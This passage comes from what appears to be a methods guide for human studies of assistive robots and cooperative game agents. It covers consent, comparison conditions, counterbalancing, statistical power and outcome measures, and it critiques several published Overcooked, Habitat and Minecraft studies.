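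Participants must be able to use the stop control throughout the task. Some participants in the feeding study controlled the robot by voice or with their mouth, which they could not do while chewing, so a spoken "stop" would not work then. Nanavati and colleagues put an accessibility button within each user's reach, while a researcher monitored the software and could end the program. Each participant should test the button before the robot first touches them, in the position they will be in during care, and again if they move from a wheelchair to a bed.

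Consent should also cover what the contact will be like. Wang and colleagues set a good example by reading participants a script. They told participants how many trials there would be, how long to hold their arm still, and that the gripper might occasionally touch them. They also said that participants could rest whenever they were tired and stop a trial at any time. A study should report how often people did so, because a robot could have few recorded failures even if participants frequently stopped it.

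Someone who cannot hold a pen needs another way to give consent, such as a recorded statement, and the ethics board should approve that method in advance. Caregivers are participants too if researchers interview them or record their work. Nanavati and colleagues obtained consent from the caregivers as well as from the man the robot fed. During early home trials, a caregiver or researcher should stay close enough to take over immediately, especially when the person being fed has food in their mouth.

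### A few target users or many stand-ins

The table shows who took part in the main trials and where each robot's movements came from. A target user is someone with the kind of impairment the robot was designed for, and a stand-in is a participant without that impairment.

| Study | Source of the movements | Target users | Stand-ins | Trials or meals per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erickson and colleagues | Learned in simulation | None | 8 | 16 trials in virtual reality |
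| Wang and colleagues | Learned in simulation | None reported | 17 | 30 dressing trials |
| Madan and colleagues | Engineered | 1 | 11 | 10 bathing trials |
| Nanavati and colleagues, on campus | Mostly engineered | 6, including a community researcher | None | 1 meal |
| Nanavati and colleagues, at home | Mostly engineered | 1 community researcher | None | 10 meals |
| Jenamani and colleagues | Engineered plans, adjusted by a language model | 2 community researchers | None | 3 meals |

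In these studies, the robots that people used at home relied mainly on engineered movements, and the robots that learned their movements in simulation had no known target users. The successful meals are therefore weak evidence that a simulation-trained robot is ready for home use.

Stand-ins are better for an early comparison of two versions of a robot because they are easier to recruit and most can tolerate many repeated trials. The 85 matched pairs in the dressing study provided strong evidence that the main policy was better than the comparison policy. Finding the same difference with two target users would have been much harder on them and would have provided less evidence about different arms. It also makes sense for stand-ins to encounter the worst faults first, because they can easily move away.

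But adding more stand-ins cannot reveal problems that only target users have. A hundred students in the bathing study might never have kept their arm turned palm down, and able-bodied diners would not have needed a joystick in front of their mouth. The stand-ins in the virtual-reality and dressing studies were also younger, all under 30, while the six people in the feeding study were between 42 and 62. Older skin may tear more easily, and stiff joints can prevent people from holding some of the arm positions that young volunteers held without difficulty.

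A few target users cannot represent all the others either. Usability grades for the same feeding robot ranged from F to A+. The robot would have looked like a failure in a study with only Participant 3 and almost finished in a study with only Participant 4.

Studies need to report community researchers' results separately. Community researchers know what matters to users and can describe a fault precisely, but they have helped to build the robot and may want it to succeed. They also have more practice with it than a new user would. Their home trials are excellent for finding problems, but average ratings should come from people outside the project.

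Researchers can test with larger groups of target users. A Cornell team tested a feeding robot with 13 care recipients at a laboratory, a medical centre and a home, according to the Advanced Science News article *Using machine learning robotic feeding system empowers users with mobility issues*. Working with a medical centre makes it easier to find people with different impairments.

A laboratory that can recruit only a few target users should give each of them several sessions and report each person's results separately, along with their impairment, posture, controls and failures. Stand-ins can do most of the repeated comparisons beforehand. The two groups' results should not be averaged together, because good ratings from the stand-ins could hide the robot's failures with the people who need it.

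## Choosing the comparisons, the order of play and the number of participants

A participant's score with an assistant is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the same person's score when working alone or a score achieved with another assistant or a human helper.

### What each comparison answers

A solo condition shows whether the assistant helps at all. The Overcooked studies by Carroll and colleagues and by Chaudhary and colleagues had no solo condition, so their results rank the agents but cannot show that any of them was better than cooking alone. In a narrow kitchen, a second cook may well get in the way more than it helps. The researcher should remove the second character from the solo condition, because an idle cook in the passage would make working alone look harder than it is.

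Comparing a new assistant with a strong existing one shows whether the new method is better. Comparing it with a version that has one part removed can show why the full version works. If the goal is hidden from the assistant, it also makes sense to include an assistant that pursues a random goal, as the Watch-And-Help study did. If people do just as well with the random-goal assistant, the real assistant's guesses about the goal are not helping them.

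Comparing the assistant with a human helper shows how much it could still improve. In PARTNR's test tasks, the robot guided by the smaller language model saved 535 steps compared with a person working alone. A human partner saved 1,270, so the robot saved about 42% as many. This percentage becomes unreliable if the human partner saves few steps, because a small change in the solo average can then shift it a lot.

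Human helpers used as a comparison should take part in the same study as the agents. Carroll and colleagues instead compared their agents with pairs of people whose games they had collected earlier as training data. They had removed the weakest of those games, which makes the pairs look better than typical players. They also scored only the first 400 steps of games that lasted about 1,200, so the pairs had no reason to rush to finish a last soup before the cutoff. This may have lowered the pairs' scores, though the researchers expect the effect to be small. Randomly assigning some of the new participants to play in pairs would have avoided both problems. Even then, an agent that beats two beginners may still be far from the best possible helper.

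### One assistant per person or all of them

Because a within-subjects study compares each person with themselves, it needs far fewer participants than a between-subjects study. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of σ and that two scores by the same person correlate at ρ. The standard error of the difference between two assistants, meaning how far chance typically moves the result, is then:

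Between-subjects, n people in each group: σ√(2/n)

Within-subjects, n people in total: σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ, the correlation between a participant's scores with the two assistants, is 0.5, a within-subjects study needs a quarter as many people as a between-subjects study for the same precision. Even if ρ is zero, it needs half as many, because everyone provides a score for each assistant.

The drawback of having each person play with several assistants is that people carry habits from one to the next. In the Cramped Room kitchen, the self-play agents of Carroll and colleagues stuck to one route for delivering soup, and people learned to keep out of the way. Someone who then met a more flexible agent might keep stepping aside unnecessarily. A between-subjects design avoids this, so it is better for studying first impressions or assistants that take people a long time to get used to. The researcher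 should then ask participants about their experience before the first game and divide experienced players and beginners evenly among the groups.

A large within-subjects study can also provide between-subjects evidence. Participants bring no habits from other conditions to the first one they play, so comparing only their first conditions gives a small between-subjects study. With 16 people and four conditions, however, that comparison has only four people per condition.

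### A Latin square for four conditions

Four conditions can come in 24 different orders, which is too many for a small study to use equally. A Latin square needs only four orders. Each condition appears once in every row and once in every column:

| Participants | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | Solo | Rival | Expert | New assistant |
| 2, 6, 10, 14 | Rival | New assistant | Solo | Expert |
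| 3, 7, 11, 15 | New assistant | Expert | Rival | Solo |
| 4, 8, 12, 16 | Expert | Solo | New assistant | Rival |

In this square, each condition also comes immediately after each of the others exactly once. A simpler square would start with solo, rival, new assistant, expert, and shift each condition one place to the left in each new row. Each condition would still appear once in each position, but the rival would come immediately after the solo condition in three of the four rows.

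Suppose each build a participant completes saves 10 actions on the next one. Each condition comes first, second, third and fourth equally often, so practice saves an average of 15 actions in every condition and does not affect the comparison. If all participants had the same order, practice would save 30 more actions in the last condition than in the first.

Practice still adds noise to individual results. In the first row, the rival comes one place after the solo build, which gives it an advantage of 10 actions. In the second row, it comes two places before the solo build, which gives it a disadvantage of 20 actions. An analysis that includes the position of each build can remove this noise.

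Laidlaw and colleagues drew four random orders of their conditions and turned them into 16, one for each participant, probably by rotating each of the four. Rotation puts every condition in each position equally often, but it may not balance which condition comes immediately before which. Puig and colleagues had three conditions in their Habitat study, and no set of three orders can balance both position and sequence. Using all six possible orders does balance both, and 30 participants would allow five for each order.

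A balanced order removes the effect of practice only if people learn about as much from each condition. A participant who has just watched an expert build a roof efficiently may copy the method when building alone, which would improve the solo results. Researchers can check for this by comparing the solo builds of participants who had already seen the expert with those of participants who had not. If the difference is large, it is safer to test the expert with a separate group.

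The researcher should assign people to the rows at random and replace anyone who drops out with a new participant in the same row.

### The same task with and without help

If a participant does the same task alone and with an assistant, practice gives the second attempt an advantage. The Minecraft study, in which participants built the same house more than once, balanced the order of the conditions. This makes the comparison fair on average, but any one person's results still include the effect of practice.

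Puig and colleagues avoided such repeats and used a Poisson mixed-effects model to estimate the average number of steps in each condition:

log(expected steps) = a + b_condition + u_person + v_home

The term a is a common starting level, and b is the effect of working alone or with one of the robots. The random intercepts u and v raise or lower the expected number of steps for a particular person or home. A slow participant has a high u in all three conditions, so that person's slowness does not count as an effect of a robot. The actual number of steps varies around the expected number according to a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts.

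Because the terms add up on a logarithmic scale, each robot's effect multiplies the number of steps by a ratio, from which the researchers obtained its relative efficiency. To analyze whether a collision happened, they used a logistic model with the same two random effects.

The description of the step model seems incomplete. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean, so episodes with a mean of 1,000 steps would have a standard deviation of only about 32. With 300 episodes per condition, the difference of 78 steps between the two robots would be about 30 times its standard error, and the p-value would be almost zero. Puig and colleagues report p = .053. They probably allowed for extra variation between episodes, which is sensible, but anyone repeating the analysis would need to know how.

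The model as described also assumes that a robot saves everyone the same percentage of steps. If some people work well with a robot and others keep getting in its way, that difference will affect all ten of a participant's episodes with that robot. The analysis should then include a random effect for each combination of person and condition, because the p-values could otherwise be too small.

Participants may also have changed homes between conditions. According to the paper, they did their ten episodes per condition in one of the test homes, but each test home had only 15 prepared episodes, too few for 30 different ones. Someone's solo home could therefore have been larger than their home with a robot, and the comparison would then depend on how well the model corrects for this.

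A new study could avoid most of these problems by rotating the episodes. With 30 episodes and three groups of ten people, the first group would do episodes 1 to 10 alone, 11 to 20 with one robot and 21 to 30 with the other. The other two groups would do the same episodes with the conditions rotated. Nobody would repeat an episode, but ten people would do each episode in each condition, so no condition could have easier tasks than another. The researcher would still vary the order of the conditions within each group.

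### How large a difference the study can detect

The next table gives the planned size of the main studies. It counts each game, build, round or trial as an episode.

| Study | Participants | Design | Episodes per person | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Between-subjects, three agents | 5 | 300 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 16 | Within-subjects, four conditions | 5, including one for practice | 80 |
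| Puig and colleagues | 30 | Within-subjects, three conditions | 30 | 900 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | Within-subjects, six agents | 6 | 240 |
| Erickson and colleagues | 8 | Within-subjects, two robots with two sets of policies | 16 | 128 |

The power of a study is its chance of finding a significant difference if there is a real one of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. For 80% of results to get that far, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The smallest difference a study can reliably detect is therefore about:

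Paired data from n people: 2.8/√n

Two groups of n people each: 2.8 × √(2/n)

These formulas are too optimistic for small studies because they assume a known standard deviation, which a real study has to estimate. The last column of this table corrects for that with the t distribution.

| Participants | Simple formula | With the t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 8, paired | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 16, paired | 0.70 | 0.75 |
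| 30, paired | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Two groups of 20 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

For two groups, these values are in standard deviations of people's scores. For paired data, they are in standard deviations of the differences between each person's two scores, which are smaller than those of the scores themselves if the two scores correlate at more than 0.5.

In the Minecraft study, the interval that Laidlaw and colleagues report for AssistanceZero's helpfulness implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If the differences between two assistants' ratings varied by about as much, 16 people would be enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.7 points on the five-point scale. AssistanceZero's lead of 1.4 points over the imitation-trained assistant was well above that, but a lead of 0.3 points could easily have gone undetected.

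A significant result from a very small study also tends to exaggerate the effect. With eight participants, the observed paired difference has to be at least 0.84 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.4 standard deviations, the result will either be non-significant or more than twice the true size.

To choose a sample size, the researcher should start from the smallest difference that would matter to users. Suppose this is half a soup per round (10 points) in Overcooked, and the differences between two agents in a pilot had a standard deviation of 25 points. The study then needs to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The simple formula gives (2.8/0.4)² = 49 people, and using the t distribution raises this to 52.

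### More episodes do not replace more people

Extra episodes reduce the noise in each participant's average, but they do not make the participants more representative. Let τ be the standard deviation of the assistant's true benefit from person to person, and let ω be the standard deviation of the chance variation in a single comparison of one episode with help and one without. With m comparisons for each of n people, the standard error of the average benefit is:

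√((τ² + ω²/m)/n)

More comparisons reduce only the second part, while more people reduce both. The next table uses invented values of 100 steps for τ and 300 steps for ω.

| People | Comparisons per person | Standard error | Smallest detectable benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 58 steps | 162 steps |
| 30 | 10 | 25 steps | 70 steps |
| 30 | 100 | 19 steps | 53 steps |
| 60 | 10 | 18 steps | 50 steps |

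Increasing the number of comparisons from one to ten is well worth it here. After that, doubling the number of participants helps slightly more than having each person play ten times as much.

An analysis that treats every episode as if it came from a different person ignores this limit. In a comparison of three groups with 60 people in total, a test with one data point per person has 57 residual degrees of freedom (60 people minus three group averages). Carroll and colleagues report 224. Their analysis adjusted for the kitchen and for "player index", which the paper does not define but probably means which of the two cooks the participant controlled. A separate term for each participant would have left fewer than 200 degrees of freedom, so the analysis seems to have treated several games by one person as games by different people.

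How much this matters depends on how similar each person's games were. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis included about 230 games, just under four per person. If two games by the same person correlated at 0.3 after allowing for the kitchen, the reported F of 6.49 should shrink to about 3.5, which with 57 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .04. With a correlation of 0.5, F would be about 2.7 and p about .08. The paper does not give the correlation, so its p-value is weaker evidence than it appears. The Fictitious Co-Play study also supports the conclusion, though.

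The tiny p-values in the study by Chaudhary and colleagues are probably a more extreme case of the same problem. A paired test with 40 people could produce the smallest one only if the average difference were more than 200,000 times its standard error.

The simplest solution is to average each participant's episodes in each condition and compare the averages. A mixed-effects model uses the data better if some episodes are missing, but it also needs a term for the participant.

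### Sample sizes in related research

*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) compared methods meant to help language models understand what people think. It planned its sample size for ratings and rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 if participants' rankings have nothing in common and 1 if everyone ranks the conditions the same way. To detect a W of 0.10 with 80% power, the study needed 37 people for four conditions or 30 for five. Five conditions need fewer people only because the test is for any agreement at all. Adding a condition would not make it easier to find out which of two particular assistants people prefer.

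The same paper cites an earlier review of user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, where the median sample was 20 people. Reviews of robot studies found larger averages of 44.7 people in *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020), which warns about low statistical power, and 60 in *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020). The standard deviation in the second review was about 75, so a few large studies probably raised the average. Researchers can use these numbers to see what is common, but a common sample size can still be too small for their question.

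Published power calculations also depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook, such as how strongly the same person's scores correlate. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) reports that 38 people in four conditions would give 96.2% power for an assumed effect size of 0.25. This matches a calculation that assumes a correlation of 0.5. If the scores were uncorrelated, the power would be only a little over 70%. A pilot in which a few people play each condition twice would give a rough estimate of the correlation.

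The required sample can also differ greatly between two comparisons in the same study. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) used videos to study how people perceive a robot they meet while walking. The results implied that 22 participants would be enough to compare a robot that used both speech and body language with one that used neither, but that comparing speech with body language would take 6,902. Comparing two assistants that differ only slightly may likewise require an impractically large study, and it would be better to choose a different task that brings out the difference.

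For a mixed-effects model, the researcher can estimate power by simulating many studies with a known benefit, analysing each one as planned, and counting how often the analysis finds the benefit. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) did this after collecting its data, using 1,000 simulated samples. With 25 participants, its experiments would have clearly supported one of the main hypotheses only 41% of the time. Simulating before recruitment is more useful because the researcher can still change the design.

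### One-sided tests, 90% intervals and multiple comparisons

A one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true difference is about 2.5 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for a two-sided test. With 16 people, the simple formula then gives a detectable difference of 0.62 standard deviations instead of 0.70. Recruiting about a quarter more people would give the same improvement, so a one-sided test is attractive for a small study. But it cannot show that an assistant makes things worse, and choosing the direction after seeing the data would double the rate of false positives.

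A 90% interval matches a one-sided test at the 5% level, and Laidlaw and colleagues used both. In a within-subjects study, an interval around the average difference between two assistants is more informative than separate intervals around each assistant's average, because the same people try both.

The 90% interval can also show that two assistants are about equally good. The researcher sets a limit in advance, for instance 5 points in Overcooked, below which a difference is too small to matter. If the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5, the assistants are equivalent by that standard. Showing this takes many participants. With 16 people and no true difference, a study has 80% power only if the limit is at least 0.73 standard deviations.

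Each additional comparison adds a chance of a false positive. Four conditions form six pairs. If the tests were independent and no condition differed from any other, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 26%. Carroll and colleagues used Tukey's method, which adjusts the tests for comparing every pair. Chaudhary and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. They compared their agent with five other agents in two kitchens, which made ten tests, so they required p < .005.

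Papers need to say whether their p-values are adjusted. One of the p-values listed by Chaudhary and colleagues is exactly 1.0, which often happens when software multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and caps the result at 1. If they used this correction, the p of .349 for the closest rival would be about .035 before it, which would make it even harder to call the two agents equivalent. Puig and colleagues do not mention a correction for their three comparisons. If their p of .053 for the two robots includes Tukey's adjustment, the unadjusted value would be about .02.

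Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. With six paired comparisons and the Bonferroni correction, a study needs about 55% more people to detect the same difference. It is usually better to name one main comparison before the study, test it at the full 5% level and treat the others as exploratory.

### Several trained copies of each assistant

The random seed used in training can change how an assistant behaves. In simulation, Puig and colleagues trained Learn-Single with three seeds, and the copies did not all concentrate on the same object. With some simulated partners, the success rate across the three copies was therefore close to 33% or 66%, depending on whether one or two of them suited the partner. In describing their study with people, Puig and colleagues do not say which copy the participants worked with. People adapt better than those simulated partners, but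 they might still find one copy easier to work with than another.

A study that tests one trained version of an assistant can show whether that version helps people. To claim that the training method is better than a rival method, the researcher needs several versions from each, trained with different random seeds. Chaudhary and colleagues trained each agent with five seeds and chose one at random for each participant, so with 40 participants, about eight people would have played with each version. The analysis should include a term for the version, because 40 people playing with five versions provide only five independent examples of what the method produces.

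### Writing the plan down in advance

Carroll, Laidlaw, Puig, Chaudhary and their colleagues do not report preregistering their studies, which would have meant publicly filing a dated plan before collecting data. Readers therefore cannot tell which comparisons the researchers planned and which they added after seeing the results. The researchers also do not explain how they chose the number of participants.

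The plan should also specify when recruitment stops. A researcher who tests the data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below .05 has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

For a new building study with the four conditions in the Latin square, the plan could contain the following:

- **Main comparison:** the new assistant against the solo condition, measured by the time needed to finish the house.
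- **Test:** a two-sided paired t-test at the 5% level, with one time per participant in each condition.
- **Participants:** 36 people, nine for each row of the square. A difference of 0.5 standard deviations requires 34, and 36 is the next multiple of four.
- **Copies:** three trained copies of the new assistant and three of the rival, each meeting 12 participants, three from each row.
- **Missing data:** the researcher replaces participants who leave because of a technical fault. Someone who gives up on a house counts as having needed the full time allowed.
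- **Secondary results:** all other comparisons, with the Bonferroni correction.

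## Measuring help from task records and from participants' ratings

A study plan has to specify its main measure, and the usual measures can give quite different results for the same session. Software can calculate some from the task record, the log of everything the participant and the assistant did. Others depend on what participants say about the assistant afterwards.

### Five measures and one invented episode

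Most published studies use one or more of these measures:

Team reward = sum of the points both players earn in an episode

Action ratio = participant's actions with the assistant ÷ participant's actions alone

Relative efficiency = 100% × steps needed alone ÷ steps needed with the assistant

Assistant's share = sub-tasks the assistant completes ÷ all completed sub-tasks

Collision rate = episodes with at least one collision ÷ all episodes

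The assistant saves actions if the action ratio is below 1, and it saves steps if the relative efficiency is above 100%. The formula for relative efficiency in the Habitat 3.0 paper has max(L_joint, E) in the denominator, which contradicts the paper's own example of a team at 200%. Dividing solo steps by team steps fits that example and reproduces the 134% that the paper reports for people working with the Learn-Single robot.

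Suppose a participant has to put eight cups in a cupboard, for 10 points each. Alone, she needs 800 steps, acting in 640 of them and standing still in the rest. With an assistant, the team finishes in 640 steps, and she acts in 400 of them. She spends 80 of those actions taking out a vase that the assistant put in the cupboard by mistake. The assistant puts away three of the cups, and the two collide twice.

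| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 80 points, the same as alone | All the time and effort saved |
| Action ratio | 400/640 = 0.625, a saving of 37.5% | Waiting, which rose from 160 steps to 240 |
| Relative efficiency | 800/640 = 125% | Who did the work |
| Assistant's share | 3/8 = 37.5% | The vase |
| Collision rate | One episode out of one | That there were two collisions, and who caused them |

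The reward shows no benefit because the episode lasts until every cup is in place. With a limit of 640 steps, the participant working alone at her usual pace would have put away six cups and earned 60 points, so the assistant would have added 20. Overcooked games have such a limit, so their scores depend on speed.

The assistant's share depends on how sub-tasks are defined. An assistant that carries every cup to the counter below the cupboard does most of the walking, but its share is zero if only cups in the cupboard count. The safest approach is to fix the list of sub-tasks before the study and count corrections separately. None of the five measures shows that the participant here spent a fifth of her actions on the vase.

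Collisions per 1,000 steps would distinguish two collisions from twenty. But a participant who has learned to keep out of the assistant's way will have few collisions even if the assistant moves badly. Researchers can also use the log to count how often the participant stops or turns back right in front of the assistant.

Averaging relative efficiency across tasks can overstate how much an assistant helps. If one task takes 1,000 steps alone and 500 with help, and another takes 500 alone and 1,000 with help, the efficiencies are 200% and 50%, which average 125%. Yet the two tasks together take 1,500 steps with or without help. Dividing the total solo steps by the total team steps gives the correct figure of 100%.

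A study also needs a rule for how to count unfinished episodes. Leaving them out makes an assistant that fails on the hardest tasks look better than it is. Recording the time limit as their completion time is better, but it still understates how long they would have taken, so the study should report the success rate alongside efficiency.

### When the participant wants something else

Points can also fail to measure help when the participant has a preference that the game does not reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studies this in an Overcooked kitchen called Distant Tomato, where players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Tomato soup takes much more walking, so an assistant trained by Fictitious Co-Play learned to make only onion soup. If a participant who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, this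 assistant may add onions to the pot, and the mixed soup is worth nothing.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), trains the assistant with partners that have preferences of their own. Each of these partners tries to maximise a hidden reward:

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

Each φ records whether an event happens, such as someone picking up a tomato or serving a soup. Its weight w sets how much the partner is rewarded or penalized for that event. The researchers drew the weights at random, trained a partner for each set of weights and kept the partners whose behavior differed most. Half of the 36 practice partners came from this process, and the other half were rewarded only for points.

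The assistant learns only from the game's points. It helps with tomato soup because that is the best way to score with a partner who insists on tomatoes. If a participant wanted something that earns no points, such as plates lined up on the counter, this training would give the assistant no reason to help.

Sixty volunteers, split into five groups with one kitchen each, tested HSP and three other assistants. They first played freely and ranked the assistants by helpfulness. Then they tried to score as high as possible. The free play is a good idea because people trying to score high may adapt to whatever the assistant does, which would hide its inflexibility.

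In free play, participants clearly preferred HSP. When they played for points, all four assistants scored about the same in two of the three onion-only kitchens, and HSP scored significantly higher in the third, Counter Circuit. The table shows the two kitchens with tomatoes. MEP and TrajDiv are variants of Fictitious Co-Play that use more varied practice partners. The ingredient counts show how many ingredients the assistant added on average to pots that already contained tomatoes.

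| Assistant | Distant Tomato: points when people preferred onions | Wrong ingredients | Correct ingredients | Many Orders: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 344 | 0.37 | 0 | 317 |
| MEP | 325 | 0.41 | 0 | 321 |
| TrajDiv | 335 | 0.38 | 0 | 324 |
| HSP | 340 | 0.21 | 1.41 | 383 |

The ingredient counts show that HSP was the only assistant that ever helped to finish a tomato soup, though it still spoiled some. This difference doesn't appear in the first column.

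The first column may also compare different kinds of players. An assistant that keeps spoiling tomato soup could lead people who like tomatoes to make onion soup instead, and their games would then count as onion games. A cleaner test would give each participant a card naming the soup to cook, hide the card from the assistant, and count how many of those soups the team delivers.

### Counting how often the players rely on each other

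A good team score can also come from a participant who does nearly everything. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, therefore measured how often one player used something the other had prepared. They described every action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and its effects, the facts it makes true. This notation, called STRIPS, comes from automated planning. An interdependence is a pair of actions by different players for which:

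effects of the giver's action ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's later action

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. For example, when a participant puts an onion on the counter, the statement "an onion is on the counter" becomes true, and it must be true before the assistant can pick the onion up.

An interdependence is constructive if the object passed contributes to the goal, as an onion does if it ends up in a served soup, and isn't passed in a circle. The giver must not get it back later in the same state, and the receiver must not have had it in that state before. Passing one onion back and forth ten times is therefore not constructive.

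Applying this definition to another task takes care. An earlier version of *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) described a rescue game in which a nurse hands a medical kit to a teammate to free up space, then takes it back to treat someone. This exchange is useful, but it counts as a circle under the definition unless the description of the kit also records that the handover was temporary.

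The researchers recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. Participants practised with a scripted partner and then played 16 one-minute rounds, each with a different trained agent. The agents came from Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, HSP and COLE, the method from *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. Participants played in Forced Coordination, where cooperation is unavoidable, and in Counter Circuit, where it is optional.

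In the table, "handovers" are constructive interdependencies per round, and "ignored" is the share of the participant's attempts to cooperate that the agent did not take up.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Handovers | Ignored | Forced Coordination: points | Handovers | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
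| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

Points and handovers correlated strongly in Forced Coordination (r = .81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = .19). Biswas and colleagues conclude that when cooperation is optional, a high reward does not prove that it occurred.

The strong correlation in Forced Coordination is nearly automatic, because three onions and one dish have to cross the counter for each soup. Assuming the usual 20 points per soup, the teams made about four handovers per soup with every agent. In Counter Circuit, the teams with COLE made only about one handover for every two soups.

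But few handovers do not necessarily mean little help. Two cooks who each make their own soup never rely on each other, yet together they may serve twice as many soups as one cook. Only a condition with one cook working alone could show this, and the study does not report one. A count of handovers measures one kind of teamwork and should be paired with a measure of time or effort.

The percentages of ignored attempts may also be too high. The software counted an onion on the counter as an attempt to cooperate because the agent could have picked it up. A beginner might have put it there just to free their hands, and 64% of the participants were new to the game. But a simulated test without this ambiguity had a similar result. When a scripted partner kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook, HSP and Fictitious Co-Play ignored all of them, MEP ignored 76%, and COLE ignored 89%.

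Yu and colleagues found an advantage for HSP in Counter Circuit with their own participants, but this study did not. HSP's teams averaged fewer points than MEP's, and HSP ignored about as many attempts as MEP did. The two studies may have used different trained copies of each agent, which is another reason to test several copies.

In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues gave agents a training bonus for constructive interdependencies. The agents then made more handovers but scored about the same, so more handovers are not valuable in themselves. Counting them is most useful for explaining a score, for example when participants keep offering onions that nobody collects.

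### What to ask participants

Participants can report things that the log barely records, such as whether they trusted the assistant or felt rushed by it. The simplest approach is to ask them immediately after each episode how helpful the assistant was overall, as the Minecraft study did. A single rating makes assistants easy to compare, but it does not show what was wrong with one that scored poorly.

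Likert items can be more specific. After each round, Biswas and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, with six statements that covered the following:

- whether the two worked together to deliver the soups, and whether the partner contributed;
- whether the participant tried to work with the partner, and whether the partner responded;
- whether the partner tried to work with the participant, and whether the participant responded.

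The last four are useful because they separate the participant's attempt to cooperate from the partner's response. A low rating for the response means little if the participant never tried to cooperate.

In Counter Circuit, the average rating was 3.33 for the partner's response and 3.31 for the partner's own attempts. Both were significantly above the neutral 3 (p = .003 and p = .006), although the agents had ignored most of the participants' apparent attempts. The significance is doubtful because the tests treated 169 answers as if they came from 169 people. Still, participants clearly saw the agents as more responsive than they appear in the log. They may have counted an agent's stepping aside as a response.

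The wording may also have raised the ratings, because all six statements are positive and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Adding a negative statement, such as "My partner got in my way", helps detect this. Someone who strongly agrees with it and with all the positive statements was probably not reading carefully. The researcher has to reverse the scores for negative statements before averaging, so that a higher number always means a better rating of the partner.

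Researchers often check whether several items belong together with Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Here, k is the number of items. If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the items' variances and α is 0. If people who give one high answer also tend to give others, the total varies more and α approaches 1. With seven items, an α of .87 corresponds to an average correlation of about .5 between items. But a high α shows only that the answers are correlated. Participants who like an assistant may rate everything about it highly, including things they hardly noticed.

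In a forced choice, as in the study by Strouse and colleagues, participants say which of two assistants they prefer. This avoids the problem that people with the same opinion may give different ratings. Yu and colleagues subtracted the percentage of people who preferred one assistant from the percentage who preferred the other. With 12 people, a vote of eight to four gives a difference of 33 percentage points, which drops to zero if two of the eight switch. With 30 people and no ties, at least 21 must choose the same assistant for a significant result in a two-sided test. A forced choice also does not show how strong people's preferences were.

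Workload scales measure how demanding participants found the task. The best known, the NASA Task Load Index, has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Participants should also fill it in after the solo condition, because a workload of 45 out of 100 with the assistant could be lower or higher than without it. It is worth reporting each scale as well as the average, since an assistant may save someone walking but require constant watching, which could leave the average unchanged.

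Free comments can reveal faults that no questionnaire item covers. Two people who do not know which assistant each comment is about can sort all the comments into categories, such as blocking, waiting and helpful surprises, so that the researcher does not pick only the most striking ones. The researcher can then report how many participants mentioned each category and how often the two people agreed.

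If possible, participants should rate the assistant before they see their score, because someone who has just read that the team earned 100 points may base the rating on that number.

### Two studies in which people preferred the new agent

In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, one of the four agents had both the highest score in the Coordination Ring kitchen (p < .001 against each of the other three) and the best ratings on every question. Each participant played 20 games of up to 40 seconds in two kitchens and rated all four agents on a seven-point scale, where higher was better for every question except the last.

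That agent had learned from eight practice partners, each trained to play in a way that did not fit with the earlier ones. Partners trained this way may learn a secret signal, such as putting a plate in an odd place, and sabotage the game with anyone who does not answer it. The researchers prevented this by sometimes switching to normal play mid-game without warning, so that partners would lose points for earlier sabotage. An agent whose practice partners had trained without this protection scored 2.48, compared with 3.68 for the best agent.

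The comments help explain the scores. One person wrote that the best agent "adapted to my moves like he can see into the future". Some praised the agent trained without the protection but said it sometimes seemed confused, possibly because some of its practice partners had been saboteurs. Participants complained that the two lowest-scoring agents blocked them or stood by the onions doing nothing, problems that a developer could not identify from a score of 2.08 alone.

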